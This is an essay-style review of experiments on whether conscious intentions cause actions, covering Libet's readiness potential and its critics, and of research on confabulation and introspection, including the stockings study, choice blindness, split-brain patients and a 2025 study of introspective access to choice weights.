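The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. Participants watched a spot move round a clock face. Libet asked them to make an abrupt movement of the right wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it, without planning it. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. In a separate series of trials, they reported when they became aware of having moved. Electrodes recorded when the muscles became active, and others on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity.

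Researchers had known since the 1960s that a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas, the readiness potential, precedes voluntary movements. In Libet's experiment, it began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active. Participants reported becoming aware of wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active, roughly 350 milliseconds after the build-up began. When people had planned the movement, the build-up began about 500 milliseconds earlier. Libet concluded that the brain decides to start the movement before the person is aware of any decision.

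Libet's original analysis used data from only five people. Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, pooled 43 studies with 804 participants and found much the same order of events. However, only six of these studies, with 53 participants in total, measured the gap between the start of the brain activity and the reported intention. The average gap was 479 milliseconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 344 to 614. So Libet was probably right about the order, but the evidence is thin for a finding that people have debated for forty years.

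The psychologists David Oakley and Peter Halligan, among others, cite such timings as evidence that consciousness does not cause behaviour. That conclusion follows from the timings only if the readiness potential marks a decision, an intention that arrives after it contributes nothing, people can date their own intentions accurately, and actions in general come about in the same way as these wrist movements. Critics have disputed all four assumptions.

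### Predicting a choice ten seconds ahead

Later experiments seemed to strengthen Libet's case by finding brain activity related to a choice much earlier than he had. Mathieson (2024), in *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, describes the two that epiphenomenalists cite most. In one, Soon and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they chose which of two buttons to press. Activity in several areas of the cortex predicted the choice with about 60% accuracy, up to ten seconds before participants were aware they had made it.

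Predictions from the scans were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A slight early leaning towards one button would be enough to explain this. So might a habit, such as avoiding the button pressed last time, which an observer could use to predict the choice without a scanner. Brain scans measure neural activity imprecisely, so the low accuracy does not prove that the early activity had only a weak influence. But it is not evidence that the brain had settled the choice ten seconds ahead.

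In 2011 Fried and colleagues used electrodes in patients' brains to record single neurons in the medial frontal cortex, a region near the midline that helps prepare movements. From this activity they could predict a decision to press a key with about 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the time when patients said they had decided. The neurons' activity changed gradually over several hundred milliseconds, and when patients chose which hand to use, neurons on the side opposite the chosen hand increased their firing more.

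This prediction is much more accurate, but it comes less than a second in advance. One would expect such activity if a decision takes time to form and people become aware of it only when it is nearly complete. The recordings do not show whether awareness of the decision then affects the hand's movement.

*Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* describes a related finding in which electrical stimulation of the medial frontal cortex gave people an urge to move a particular part of the body, and stronger stimulation at the same place made the body move. That suggests that the brain activity produces the urge and the urge produces the movement. But the finding would also fit if the activity produces the urge and the movement separately, and the movement simply needs more current. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations because the stimulation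 acted on the brain tissue, and nobody changed the urge while leaving everything else alone.

### Fluctuations that look like a build-up

A single readiness potential is hard to see amid the brain's other electrical activity. Researchers therefore align recordings of many movements at the moment each movement began and average the activity that came before it. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, argued that this procedure can produce a gradual build-up even if nothing in the brain begins at the time the build-up appears to start.

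According to their model, an instruction to move at some point in the next several seconds gives the motor system a steady push that is too weak to cause a movement by itself. Activity in the system also fluctuates at random, and a movement begins when a fluctuation carries the activity over a threshold.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, simulated the model with its original settings. Over each short time step Δ*t*, the activity *x* changes by

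(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cε*√Δ*t*

where *I* is the steady push, *k* is a leak that pulls high activity back down, *ε* is a random number drawn afresh at each step, and *c* sets the size of the noise. With *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, the push and the leak balance when *x* reaches 0.22. The threshold is 0.298, so without noise the person would never move. With *c* = 0.1, however, *x* typically strays about 0.1 above or below its resting level, so sooner or later it will cross the threshold.

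If a researcher averages the activity before many such crossings, the result is a curve that rises gradually towards the movement, much like the readiness potential. Every recording ends at the threshold, and because activity changes smoothly, it was probably fairly high just before. Further back, the recordings have less and less in common, so their average is flat.

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, point out that researchers using Libet's method look for a build-up in brain activity before every movement, but don't look for a movement after every build-up. The same problem would arise if we studied a dog wandering about an unfenced garden by looking only at the times it stepped into the road. If we averaged its path over the minute before each of those times, the dog would seem to have been heading steadily for the road, because we would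 have left out all the times it came almost as close and wandered off again.

In this model, the brain decides when to move only when the activity crosses the threshold. This happens much later than the start of the readiness potential, so there is much less of a gap, if any, before the moment people report becoming aware of their intention. Schurger and colleagues also predicted that if a sound interrupts people at random and they have to respond quickly, they will be fastest when their activity happens to be near the threshold. Fast responses should therefore follow a slow build-up that began well before the sound, even if the person was not preparing to move. A second experiment confirmed this.

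The model removes one argument for epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't show that consciousness has any effect, because a random fluctuation could trigger the movement and the awareness separately. The readiness potential might also still help predict movements, as *Free Will and Neuroscience* notes, even if its beginning does not mark a decision.

Not everyone accepts that the build-up is mostly noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people skip the wait for a visual target whenever they chose, and compared these skips with ones made on instruction. Recordings of brain activity became more alike from trial to trial before self-initiated skips, which suggests that some consistent preparation comes first. The random model could reproduce this, but only if it also assumed that the noise decreases before people act. In *Effects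 of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement* (January 2026), 28 people bent their elbows against different loads. Heavier loads went with larger readiness potentials, which looks more like preparation for effort than a by-product of averaging.

Even if the build-up reflects preparation, it need not be a decision that people later become aware of. Gavenas and colleagues tested that idea in 2025 without a clock. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they liked. On some trials, a tone sounded at a random moment, and the students had to stop before pressing and then say whether they had already been preparing to move.

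Earlier researchers had found a build-up of brain activity before the tone when people answered yes and none when they answered no. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that this was because the "yes" trials included some in which the movement was already unstoppable. They set aside the trials in which students pressed the bar within 200 milliseconds of the tone. In the remaining trials, brain activity before the tone was much the same whether students answered yes or no. The data were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. When they put the excluded trials back among the "yes" trials, a build-up appeared again.

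This doesn't fit well with Libet's interpretation. If an unconscious decision started the readiness potential and people then became aware of that decision, there should have been a larger build-up before the "yes" answers. In simulations, the model that best matched the results combined random fluctuations with answers based on how activity changed just after the tone. So people may answer such questions partly by checking on themselves when asked, rather than by recalling an intention that was already conscious.

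### Fuses and vetoes

Even if Libet was right that the readiness potential marks the unconscious start of a movement, the conscious intention could still move the wrist, because causes can have causes. Mele compares denying this to arguing that a burning fuse can't make a firecracker explode because someone had to light the fuse.

An epiphenomenalist can reply that the brain activity causes the intention and the movement separately, as in Huxley's example of the greyhound. But Libet's timings would be the same if the brain activity caused the intention, which then caused the movement, so epiphenomenalists need other support for a common cause. Mathieson rightly complains that they often suggest one without offering any such support.

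Libet himself thought consciousness could still affect behaviour, because the last 200 milliseconds before a movement gave people time to become aware of what they were about to do and veto it. His opponents answered that unconscious brain activity must also cause the veto. Mathieson points out that this repeats the same mistake, because a veto with unconscious causes could still stop the movement.

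A better objection is that people may not have enough time to veto a movement. Gavenas and colleagues cite evidence that people can no longer cancel a self-initiated movement once it is less than about 200 milliseconds away. In the meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues, people reported becoming aware of their intention an average of only 122 milliseconds before they moved. If both figures are right, awareness usually comes too late for a veto. The comparison is rough, because people who hear a signal to stop need time to react to it, while someone who changes their own mind has no signal to wait for. The reported times of awareness may also be wrong.

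A speaker at a meeting of the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium described experiments in which readiness potentials did not always lead to movement, and in which people could still abort a movement they had prepared. This is good evidence that a readiness potential does not make movement inevitable, but it does not show that people's awareness of the coming movement allows them to stop it.

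### Can people time their own intentions?

People's reports of when an urge began depend on how researchers ask for them. In the studies that Braun and colleagues pooled, people who entered the time with a mouse or keyboard dated their intention to 131 milliseconds before the movement, while people who said the time aloud dated it to 56 milliseconds before. People asked about an "urge" gave earlier times than those asked about an "intention" (160 milliseconds versus 98), but that difference could be due to chance.

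Changes of this size make little difference to an average gap of 479 milliseconds. The effect of question order is more worrying. In two sets of studies, some participants reported when they became aware of moving in the first block of trials, and when they became aware of intending to move in the second. They dated the intention earlier than the movement, as Libet's participants had. Participants who started with the intention gave nearly the same time for both. Perhaps people don't notice a separate urge until an earlier question about the movement leads them to look for something that comes before it. If so, the reported times may reflect how people interpret the instructions more than when a conscious intention arises.

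Libet's own theory of perception gives another reason for caution. *Decoding time from space*, a 2026 review of the clock method, explains that he believed conscious experience of a stimulus takes about half a second to develop, but that people date it back to when the stimulus occurred. If people can be that wrong about when they felt a touch, we have little reason to trust their reports of when they felt an urge to within a fifth of a second.

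Stockdale argues that the clock method has a deeper problem, which is that it relies on participants to notice their intention and then report where the spot was. Experimenters trust these reports because they assume that participants' awareness leads them to note the time. According to *The Libet paradigm and a dilemma for epiphenomenalism* (2024), a study that relies on reports of awareness can't support epiphenomenalism, because the experimenters would first have to rule out that consciousness has effects. If it has none, it is unclear why the reports should be evidence of when it occurred.

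An epiphenomenalist can answer, as Robinson does about toothache, that one brain event produces both the awareness and the report. Mathieson replies that this is an empirical claim and that its defenders need evidence for it. That is fair, but these experiments don't provide evidence for the opposite claim either, because the experimenters assume that awareness causes the reports.

Stockdale's argument also does not count against the more modest view that awareness of an intention affects what people report but does not help to move the wrist. The psychologist Daniel Wegner seems to have had roughly this view in mind.

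### Movements nobody had a reason to make just then

Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Mele compares them to a shopper facing a shelf of identical tins of tomato soup, who has to take one but has nothing to deliberate about. It would make sense for the brain to break such ties automatically. But even if it does, we can't infer that the same mechanism settles whether people take a job or cheat on their taxes, because in those cases they care which option they choose and often think about it beforehand.

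Maoz and colleagues tested whether the readiness potential also precedes choices that matter. They showed 18 people the names of two charities at a time. In some blocks of trials, the participants pressed a key to choose which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and the key presses were the same, so the main difference was whether the choice had consequences.

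People took 2.3 seconds on average to choose when the choice mattered and 1 second when it did not. When it mattered, 91% of their choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities, compared with 52% when it did not. A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found none before the consequential ones. Fourteen of the 18 participants showed a significant build-up before arbitrary choices, and only five did before consequential ones.

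The participants took longer over the consequential choices, which might have hidden a readiness potential. To check this, the researchers compared the people who were quickest at the consequential choices with those who were slowest at the arbitrary ones, and found the same pattern. The evidence that the readiness potential was completely absent before consequential choices is weaker than the evidence that it differed between the two kinds of choice. The first statistical test for its absence was inconclusive, and a second, with a different baseline, gave only moderate support.

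The result fits Schurger's model well. Random fluctuations can determine when someone moves if nothing else does, but a preference for one charity should determine which charity they choose. The experiment shows that we can't treat the readiness potential as a general sign that the brain has decided something. It does not show that the preference worked by being conscious. Some other unconscious activity, which the researchers were not measuring, might precede consequential choices.

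Libet's participants had a reason to move at some point, since they had agreed to take part and understood the instructions. They were conscious of this reason before any readiness potential began. *The performance of mind*, published in January 2026, argues that the participants had already made the conscious decision to move, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came later. Similarly, Ana has a reason to walk to work, but none to step out of the door at one second rather than the next. Even if a random fluctuation settles when she steps out, her wish for exercise may still be why she is walking.

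This limits what any experiment of this kind can show about reasons. Libet's participants gave no reasons for moving when they did, so there were no stated reasons to test. *Action fluency and conscious intention*, a 2026 study, lists responsiveness to reasons as one of the features that make an action voluntary, along with consciousness, spontaneity and the lack of an immediate external trigger. Most experiments study one of these features at a time, and reasons play little part in Libet's. His results therefore bear at most on whether Ana's awareness of deciding to take the first step starts her legs moving, not on whether her desire for exercise gets her to walk.

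### The cursor that someone else stopped

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), Wegner used Libet's results alongside a different kind of evidence. According to his theory of apparent mental causation, people infer that their thoughts cause their actions rather than perceiving it directly. They feel that they willed an act if a matching thought came just before it and nothing else seems to have caused it. Wegner thought that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the act, and that people mistakenly conclude that the thought caused the act.

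In a 1999 experiment known as "I Spy", Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested how people infer that they intended an act. A participant and a person secretly working for the experimenters wore headphones, rested their hands on a small board attached to a computer mouse, and together moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty small objects. The experimenters' helper sometimes made the cursor stop on a particular object. Participants then rated how far they had intended the stop. Mele reports that, for these forced stops, their average ratings were higher if they had heard the object's name through their headphones shortly before.

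The experimenters were a common cause of the thought and the event that followed it. They prompted the participant to think of a swan, for example, and separately arranged for the cursor to stop on one. Participants tended to take some credit for the stop, so people evidently can't always tell from experience whether their thoughts caused something. But the experimenters needed an accomplice to keep the thought from causing the stop, so the result doesn't show that thoughts have no effect when there is no accomplice.

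The study's finding is also more modest than it can sound. Participants shared control of the mouse and gave ratings on a scale, so they may have felt only that they had contributed to the stop. They did not confidently report having acted alone.

Wegner collected many cases of the opposite mistake, in which people do things without realising it. Some came from facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand of someone with autism or cerebral palsy at a keyboard. People who had barely communicated before appeared to type whole sentences, but the helpers were unknowingly controlling what they typed. In another case, a person counting the clicks of a metronome made tiny hand movements in time with it.

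Wegner generalised from cases like these by insisting that "it has to be one way or the other". Either conscious will produces our behaviour and automatic actions are oddities, or an automatic system produces nearly all of it and the feeling of will is an extra. Mele sees no reason to accept this choice. Some actions might depend on conscious intentions and others not, and many might depend on both conscious intentions and automatic processes. The last seems true of a helper who consciously decides to assist a client and then types the client's messages without knowing it.

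Mele also imagines a version of Libet's experiment in which participants consciously decide when to move and then move in response to the decision. If they can do this, he argues, the decision is as much a cause of the movement as a starting signal would be. The decision would still be a cause even if an unconscious decision could have produced the same movement. Similarly, if Billy's sister drives him to work, her driving is a cause of his arriving at noon, even if his brother would otherwise have got him there at the same time. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a cause must be indispensable. It won't persuade an epiphenomenalist who thinks the decision and the movement have a common cause, because that person would deny that the participants were moving in response to their decisions at all.

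Wegner's view was milder than the word "epiphenomenon" suggests. He compared the feeling of willing an act to a compass, which shows a ship's course without steering it. On his account, people learn from the feeling which actions are probably their own. Mele points out that if people learn anything from the feeling, it affects them, and if they then talk about it, it affects their bodies too. A compass can also change a ship's course if somebody reads it and turns the wheel. If Ana's feeling that she chose to walk makes her more likely to walk again tomorrow, it affects her behaviour, whatever caused this morning's walk.

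## How often are people wrong about why they acted?

Unlike Libet, some psychologists have tested people's stated reasons by influencing what they do and then asking them why they did it. People who leave out the influence, or name something that had no effect, may be making a mistake that psychologists call confabulation. Ana makes this mistake if she walks to avoid her colleague but sincerely says that she walks for the exercise.

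### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe two studies they ran in shops, presented as a consumer survey. In one, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each person said which item was the best quality and why they had chosen it. People favoured items towards the right of the display, and almost four times as many chose the right-most stockings as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. The researchers found the position effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people through the smell of the garments.

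People readily gave other reasons. Gascón (2021) notes in *Why Did You Really Do It?* that only a quarter of those who chose stockings needed prompting to explain their choice, and most cited the knit, weave, sheerness, elasticity or workmanship.

In a third study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". They were then asked to name a detergent, among other things, and the pair made them more likely to say "Tide". On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still recall the pairs, but hardly any mentioned them as a reason. Students said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

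People also credit things that had no effect. A group of 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

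Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, and they typically thought of this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew from other trials didn't help. All of these people credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

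Maier's experiment is the hardest of these to explain away, because people cited a decoy instead of the real cause. The word study is weaker evidence. If the word pairs doubled the number of people who gave the expected word, about half of those people would have given it anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may have been right for them. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the influences they studied may often have been necessary for a response without being its most important cause. They also conceded that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The figures show that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them would have chosen differently if someone had rearranged the table.

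### Guessing like an observer

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for their reasons, they judge what would plausibly cause such behaviour, using ideas they share with those around them, rather than looking inside themselves and finding the cause. On this theory, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties in general. He can use his private knowledge to check that people he dislikes weren't there, but he can't observe his liking for the guests causing his enjoyment.

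According to this theory, people should be right about why they acted when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't. They should also do no better than an outsider. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and reported how each of the five factors had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file predicted the effects from a one-line description of each factor.

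| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that an academic record ought to count, and the observers were just as accurate. For the other three judgements, the readers' reports were nearly useless but still close to the observers' guesses.

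This is the best evidence for the theory, though each correlation compares only five pairs of averages. Averaging can also hide accurate individual reports. If one reader minded the spilt coffee, another found it endearing, and both said so, both would be right, but their answers would cancel out in the average.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. This is a sensible test of whether people have special access to their reasons, but it does not test whether the reasons they give are true. In Gascón's example, a man buys a bottle of water and says that he was thirsty. He is right, even though anyone could have guessed his reason and he may have worked it out in the same way.

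### The chicken claw and the shovel

Some of the most vivid examples of confabulation come from patients whose surgeons treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. In most of these patients only the left hemisphere can speak, and a picture shown briefly on the left side of their field of vision reaches only the right hemisphere.

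In an experiment that Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in 1978, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. He then picked out related pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In similar experiments, a patient whose right hemisphere had read an instruction to walk would get up and then explain that he was going to get a drink.

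Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that produces explanations of whatever the person does. NEJM Clinician places it in the left frontal cortex and notes that its explanations can be wrong.

Here we know what caused the act, because the experimenters controlled the visual input to each hemisphere. The patient's answer about the shovel was false, and he gave it as readily as his true answer about the chicken. But surgery had cut the route by which information about the snow would normally have reached his speaking hemisphere. The experiment therefore shows that people can explain an act fluently without any information about its cause, but not how often people with intact brains lack that information.

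### Defending the wrong face

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's article but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had already devised a method that could detect confabulation in individuals as well as in groups.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed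 something raised the figure to no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but not when the two faces were less alike.

Most participants then explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn, apparently remembering the face they had chosen. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those explanations and ordinary ones. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite to object.

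In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the opposite mistake. People confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they had reached it by the wrong action, so they seem to work out which face they chose partly from what they remember doing.

Many of the explanations given after a swap were general enough to fit either woman, so only the specific ones prove confabulation. In those cases, the participants had first accepted a false belief about which face they had chosen. They had no true answer to give when asked to explain a choice they had never made. In the stockings study, by contrast, people had chosen the pair they were explaining.

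Ordinary explanations sound the same as confabulations, but this doesn't show that they are confabulations too, a more radical conclusion that Johansson and colleagues considered. True explanations could sound just like false ones. We therefore can't tell whether a reason is true from how confidently or vividly someone gives it. Confidence may be a poor guide particularly when people have little to go on, since *People confabulate with high confidence* connects confident confabulation with decisions that had only weak internal support.

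### When the reasons run out

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt studied people who could not defend their moral judgements. In his best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody, and come to no harm. Most people say this was wrong. When they mention birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminds them that the story excludes both. Many then drop the reason but keep the judgement. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, quotes a participant who could not imagine changing their mind but could not explain what they felt.

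Sandis, who is generally sceptical about claims of confabulation, accepts that the reasons in these interviews are epiphenomenal. He thinks that disgust causes the judgement and that the participants hold it for no reason.

Later work makes this less clear. In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported that many people did not believe the siblings' encounter would be harmless. Others thought incest was wrong whether or not it hurt anyone. An interviewer who treats such answers as refuted will greatly overestimate how often people lack reasons. If someone gives up one reason but keeps the judgement, that reason may still have contributed to it, because another may have been enough to support it. But if participants really abandon every reason and remain just as certain, that is good evidence that none of those reasons was sustaining the judgement.

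### Professor Moody marks some essays

Sandis thinks psychologists have misread most of the other experiments. He distinguishes people's motivating reasons, the considerations they act on, from the facts that explain why those considerations appealed to them. His example is Professor Moody, whose moods affect his marking although he believes he marks purely on merit. When Moody is in a bad mood, he finds a student's reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though he might have found it imaginative in a better mood.

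Moody's bad mood explains why the reference struck him as pedestrian, why he thought this counted against the essay, and how much weight he gave it. But his reason for the low mark is that the reference is pedestrian, not that he is in a bad mood. He is mistaken about how reliable his marking is, and perhaps about the essay, but not about his reason.

Sandis applies this to the stockings. A pair's position may explain why it seemed smoother than the others, but the shopper's reason for choosing it was still that it seemed smoother. If so, her mistake is about the quality of the stockings. Sandis complains that Nisbett and Wilson treated people's reasons for choosing and the factors that influenced them as if they were the same. We can say that BSE was the reason for a cow's death, but not that it was the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, position can be a reason why the shopper chose a pair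 without being *her* reason for choosing it. When she denied that position had mattered, she may have been correctly answering a question about her reasons.

He also denies that such reasons are idle. In an experiment that the journalist Vance Packard described in the 1950s, housewives tried three boxes of detergent for delicate clothes. The detergents were identical, but the women complained that the one in the yellow box was too strong and the one in the mainly blue box left clothes looking dirty. They praised the one whose box combined the colours. According to Sandis, the box affected their preference by making them believe that its contents were better. Their belief would have been idle only if the box had made them prefer that detergent whatever they thought of it.

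Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), give a similar account, which they credit to earlier critics, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. They distinguish a decision's immediate triggers from the earlier causes of those triggers. Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, having forgotten that she got the belief from her mother. It would be odd to say that she doesn't know why she ordered it. In the stockings study, people looked at the pairs from left to right. If they preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the one before, they would always choose the last of several identical pairs. Position would then matter only because it set the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to viewing one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and choosing the last, which does not mean that Thursday unconsciously influenced the choice.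 *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection.

Whether the shopper gave her real reason depends on when the stockings came to seem better to her. If their position made them seem better and she chose them because of that, she told the truth. But their position may have led her to choose them, and she may have thought of the finer knit only when the interviewer asked why. Nobody recorded what she thought of the knit before she chose, so the evidence doesn't confirm the first version, although Sandis says it does.

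The interviewers had asked which pair was the best quality, so "it seemed better made" mostly repeats her choice. Saying that the knit was finer would be more informative. But if Newell and Shanks are right about the rule, she might have reached the last pair without noticing any difference in the knit. She would then be right that she was judging quality, but would have invented the detail about the knit.

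Gascón goes too far in the other direction. He agrees with Sandis that the stockings' position was an explanatory reason and not a motivating one, but he thinks the qualities people cited could not have influenced their choices. A false belief that the stockings differed in quality could still have motivated people, as Othello's false belief that Desdemona is unfaithful motivates him.

One could test Moody by convincing him that the reference to Iglesias was witty after all. If he then raised the mark, his stated reason had affected it. If he found a new fault and left the mark alone, his stated reason probably hadn't affected it, unless he already had that fault in mind.

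Even where Sandis is right, his answer may not satisfy the person asking. A student whose essay was as good as her friend's wants to know why she got a lower mark, and the answer is that Moody, who marked it, was in a bad mood. Sandis also describes Frank, who hires Arno over Maureen because an unconscious bias against women makes him believe, falsely, that Arno types faster. Frank correctly reports the consideration he acted on, but Maureen still lost the job because of his bias. Sandis thinks the distinction between Frank's reason and his bias matters legally, because Frank intentionally hired the person he took to be the faster typist and did not intentionally discriminate. The distinction does matter for judging Frank, but Maureen wants to know why she didn't get the job, and the reason Frank gives doesn't mention his bias.

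Ana's reasons could be related in the same way. If exercise appeals to her more in the mornings because she dreads her colleague, she may still be right that she walks for the exercise.

### Remembering and inferring

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed that people can reliably report what they were attending to, because it was in their short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something they didn't attend to, they have to infer an answer.

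The timing and wording of the question therefore matter. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report each thought as they have it. People who describe afterwards how they handled a long series of problems have forgotten most of the details, and practice may have made some steps so automatic that there was little to notice. Specific answers are also better evidence than general ones. Someone who says she broke a problem into smaller parts may be guessing, but if she immediately names the parts, and they fit the way she solved it, she is probably remembering.

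This explains much of what Nisbett and Wilson found without implying that people never know their own reasons. A shopper attends to the fabric, not its position on the table. But it also implies that people will leave an influence out of even an honest and immediate report if it works without attracting their attention.

Newell and Shanks set out four requirements for a fair test of awareness. Researchers should ask about the information people actually used to decide, ask as soon as possible, give people the same cues they had when deciding, and avoid questions that invite them to say what sounds acceptable. Many well-known studies fail at least one requirement.

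Better methods sometimes reveal more self-knowledge. In an older study, 13 stockbrokers rated how much they relied on each of eight indicators, and their ratings correlated only 0.34 with the weights inferred statistically from their decisions. A later study asked doctors to recognise their own habits of judgement instead of describing them. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, they looked at 12 bar charts, one of which showed how much weight they had given to each fact about the patients, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own approach. They included the right chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In another experiment, people rated their reliance on each clue immediately after each prediction, and these ratings agreed well with the clues they actually used.

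Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers did, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's theory. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences in the kinds of decision they reviewed. That is fair for many of the studies, but a study that fails to show an influence was unconscious doesn't show that it was conscious. The doctors were also not especially good at recognising themselves, since about half the time the right chart was not among their three choices.

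### A hundred homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested self-knowledge on a larger scale in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, using a table that listed nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each feature and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: relying on a single feature, counting all the features they cared about equally, or considering only which option was better on each feature and not by how much.

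The researchers then worked out from each person's choices how that person had decided. In the simplest case, the value of a home is the sum of its scores on the nine features, each multiplied by a weight. A computer finds the weights that best predict the person's choices. Only 40% of these participants decided this way, though earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did. The others took shortcuts, so the older method would have made some accurate reports look wrong.

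People's reported weights were close to the fitted ones. The within-person correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

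Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that an observer could do as well as the person choosing. Each observer saw all the choices one participant had made, and earned more money for describing that person's method accurately. Nisbett and Bellows had given their observers only a summary of the possible influences, so this was a much harder test of people's own reports. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, still well below the choosers' own.

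This suggests people were not just applying common knowledge or studying their own choices as an observer would. They may still have used private knowledge about themselves, such as a memory of hating life in a small flat. Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out, but they think it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

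Specialists underestimated the correlation. When the researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and others in the field, the average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80 or higher, and senior academics did worst, with an average guess of 0.32.

These results are compatible with the stockings experiment because the two studies tested knowledge of different things. Every feature in the tables was relevant and in plain view, and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nobody asked whether the left-hand option had an advantage. A person could know precisely how much she cares about kitchens without knowing that she favours whatever she saw last. An accurate report also doesn't prove that consciously weighing the features produced the choice, since an unconscious process could have produced both the choice and an accurate awareness of what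 mattered.

### What the error rates measure

Researchers who study visual illusions can make almost everyone misjudge the length of a line. They drew the lines to mislead, so they don't infer that people usually misjudge lengths. Most experiments on confabulation have a similar design. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They added that their own predictions of what would influence people were mostly mistaken, so they weren't very good at choosing such situations. But they were still looking for cases where people would fail rather than sampling ordinary decisions.

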